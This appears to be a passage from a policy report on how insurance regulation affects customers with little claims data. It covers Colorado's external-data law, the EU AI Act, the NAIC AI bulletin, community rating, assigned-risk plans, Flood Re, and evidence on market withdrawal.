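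ProPublica compared quotes for the same careful driver in different areas with each area's average claims per car. In California, eight of 21 insurers charged over 10% more in risky minority areas than in other areas of similar risk. In Illinois, which regulates car insurance much less, 33 of 34 did. This is at most suggestive evidence that regulation reduces such gaps, because the states differ in many ways besides their laws and premiums in the study followed the claims figures only loosely.

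California also dealt with thin local data in car insurance by supplying more data, as a public wildfire model does for wildfire risk. The California Department of Insurance's *1996 Bands Manual* states that most insurers had too few claims to estimate a zip code's risk reliably, and gives them the combined experience of all insured vehicles. It uses six years of claims and, where a zip code was still too small, applies credibility weighting with a larger surrounding area as the comparison. The shared data helped small insurers most and required no cross-subsidy.

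For businesses, the nearest equivalent is in workers' compensation, the compulsory American insurance for injuries at work. An employer too new or too small for its own claims record to count gets a multiplier of 1.00, which gives the average price for its type of work. This is the credibility formula with Z set to zero. This method requires someone to have already classified the type of work and counted its injuries.

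### Testing models and documenting them

Colorado's 2021 law restricts how insurers use outside data about consumers, such as credit scores, purchases, education and court records, and the models built on that data. An insurer may not use either in a way that leads to disproportionately bad outcomes for people of a particular race, sex, religion, disability or other protected trait, if those outcomes go beyond what their claims and costs reasonably justify. Because the law applies to outcomes, it can cover proxies for these traits, which a plain ban on using the traits does not.

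Colorado has put the law into practice slowly. Its rules on how insurers must govern their models took effect for life insurance in November 2023, and the state extended them to private car insurance and health plans in October 2025. A draft testing rule for life insurers, published in 2023, would have gone further by requiring them to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in price, would have led to a closer look at each outside variable.

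Such a test would catch some harm from missing data. In the last section's example, comparing approval rates would have exposed the insurer that refused everyone in group B for lack of data. If the insurer instead accepted everyone, both groups would pay the same on average and the insurer would pass, although the safest members of group B would still be overcharged. Thin-file customers are not a protected group, so the test would detect harm to them only where they overlap with one. Colorado has published no estimate of the law's effect on premiums.

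In the European Union, the AI Act classes systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as "high-risk". Insurers that use them will have to manage the risks, keep records, provide human oversight and assess the effect on people's rights. Car and home insurance are outside this category. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July has postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026), so they can't yet have affected premiums. The requirement most relevant to data-poor people is that training data be sufficiently representative of those on whom a system is used. Developers will have to look for groups with little data, but the requirement can't supply claims records that don't exist.

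The AI Act ended up broader than some lawyers had expected. *Use of Big Data Analytics and Sensor Technology in Consumer Insurance Context* (2022) called it highly unlikely that the law would treat insurance underwriting as high-risk, and recommended regular audits of insurers' algorithms and a limit on how far back they may look in a person's online history. Older European rules may already have had more effect than the AI Act. *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* (van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes, 2024) suggests that data protection and discrimination law has slowed insurers' use of new data compared with other countries, though it adds that Dutch insurers were also unconvinced of the value of social media data.

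American regulators work partly through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model rules for states to adopt. Its 2023 bulletin on AI calls for every insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems, including models bought from outside firms, and to show it to regulators on request. About half the states have adopted the bulletin, and in 2026 roughly a dozen have been testing a common set of questions for examining insurers. The bulletin restates that existing law on unfair discrimination applies to AI. It does not ban any factors or set prices, so its direct cost is the expense of paperwork, which a small insurer spreads over fewer policies than a large one.

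### Rules that secure cover

Other laws address customers who can't get a policy. Since these laws mostly apply regardless of the insurer's reason for refusing, they can help someone whose risk is unknown as easily as someone whose risk is known to be high.

| Arrangement | What insurers must do | Who pays for the higher risks | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed acceptance with community rating, as in US individual health insurance | Accept every applicant and ignore health when setting the price | Healthier customers, and taxpayers through subsidies | People who apply outside the enrolment period |
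| Assigned-risk plans for US car insurance | Take a share of the drivers whom ordinary insurers refuse | Those drivers through higher prices, and other drivers when that isn't enough | Unlicensed drivers, and those who want more than basic cover |
| Flood Re in the UK | Nothing compulsory except a levy, in return for the right to pass on flood risk at a fixed price | All households with home insurance | Homes built since 2009, and businesses |

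Community rating means charging everyone in an area the same or nearly the same price. Since 2014, American health insurers selling to individuals have had to accept everyone, and may charge an older adult at most three times what a young one pays. The rejections that Hendren studied in that market are no longer allowed. An applicant without medical records now gets the same price as one with extensive records, which makes this the strongest protection for data-poor people in any of these laws. It is also the most expensive of these protections. Average premiums in the states using the federal marketplace rose from $2,784 in 2013 to $5,712 in 2017, according to the US health department. Richer benefits and sicker customers both contributed to the increase, and subsidies shielded many buyers from it.

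Assigned-risk plans divide drivers who have been refused cover among insurers in proportion to each insurer's sales. A driver with no history can join by holding a licence and paying the premium. The system runs with little trouble as long as few people need it. When a state holds ordinary prices too low, insurers refuse more drivers and the plan grows. New Jersey's version, a jointly run pool set up in the 1980s, came to insure about half the state's drivers and ran up a debt of more than $3 billion, which drivers and insurers had to pay off.

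Flood Re began in 2016. Home insurers still sell and service the policies, but they can pass the flood risk to Flood Re for a fixed premium based on the home's council tax band, a rough measure of its value. A levy on all home insurers, £160 million a year since April 2025, covers the rest of the cost. Flood Re reports that only 9% of households with earlier flood claims could get quotes from two or more insurers before it opened, and that nearly all could choose among several afterwards.

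Flood Re's fixed premium was designed for houses known to flood, but it also limits the extra charge for uncertainty on homes that are hard to assess. If an insurer thinks the flood cost of an unusual house could be anywhere from £50 to £600 a year, and Flood Re's price is £200, the insurer can pass the risk on for £200 without resolving the doubt or adding a loading for it. The scheme is due to close in 2039, by which time flood defences and fully risk-based prices are supposed to have replaced it.

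### Do limits raise average prices or drive insurers away?

Insurers have long objected that such limits add costs as well as redistributing them. ABI (2010), a report for the Association of British Insurers, argued that a ban on using sex would inevitably create costs and that consumers would bear them. Costs could plausibly rise because insurers have to rebuild their formulas and, being less sure who will buy at the new prices, have a reason to add a margin for uncertainty. In their review of earlier work, Aseervatham and colleagues cite estimates by the consultancy Oxera that equal prices for the sexes in Belgian and Dutch car insurance were higher than the weighted average of separate prices for men and women. They also cite older evidence that car premiums rose after similar laws in Montana and Michigan, part of it from an industry research body.

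The British figures neither confirm nor refute this. If equal numbers of young men and women were insured, the changes MoneySupermarket measured would have raised their average premium by about £24, or under 2%. Canadian Underwriter reported that premiums for women in other age groups had not risen and that prices were generally falling. In April 2013 the UK also changed its law on injury claims to cut legal costs, so later prices reflect both reforms. These price movements could easily obscure a margin of a few per cent.

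In California, Consumer Watchdog credits Proposition 103 with saving drivers more than $100 billion, while the International Center for Law & Economics' *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation* calls its system slow, imprecise and inflexible. Neither claim is much evidence about the effect of ranking factors, because the same measure also required refunds and approval of insurers' overall rates, which probably affected the average price more.

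A ban can also improve the mix of customers in one part of a market. In Germany, well-paid employees and the self-employed may choose between public and private health insurance, and private insurers used to charge women more. Huang and Salm (2018), in *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection*, found that after this pricing was banned, women became more likely, relative to men, to switch to private cover. Since women have higher health costs on average, this reduced private insurers' advantage in attracting low-cost customers and left the public system with fewer high-cost ones.

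The more serious risk is that insurers withdraw from the market, as they did in Washington state. In 1993 the state required health insurers to accept everyone at community rates and required residents to be insured. Two years later the legislature repealed the requirement on residents but kept most of the other rules. People could then wait until they were ill to buy insurance, and by late 1999 insurers had stopped selling new individual policies almost everywhere in the state. They returned after a 2000 law let them send the costliest applicants, about 8%, to a separate pool. Withdrawal was also Frederick Hoffman's response to the Massachusetts law of 1884.

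Nothing similar followed the European ban on sex-based prices or the bans on genetic tests. Drivers must buy insurance, so safe drivers can't leave the market, and insurers kept most of their other rating factors. The danger is greatest when a law forbids insurers to charge for a large difference in cost, lets low-risk customers go without insurance, and either lets insurers refuse high-risk customers or gives them no way to recover the loss from covering them.

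If a regulator doesn't let insurers charge for uncertainty, their safest response to a business in a new activity with no claims record is to decline it. The business then ends up in the surplus lines market, where the price rules don't apply. Few of the protections in this section cover such businesses. Colorado's law exempts most commercial insurance except small policies, the AI Act's insurance provision covers only individuals, and Flood Re excludes businesses. Employers can always get workers' compensation insurance because the state requires it and provides an insurer of last resort, but a firm whose liability policy now excludes generative AI has no similar right to that coverage.
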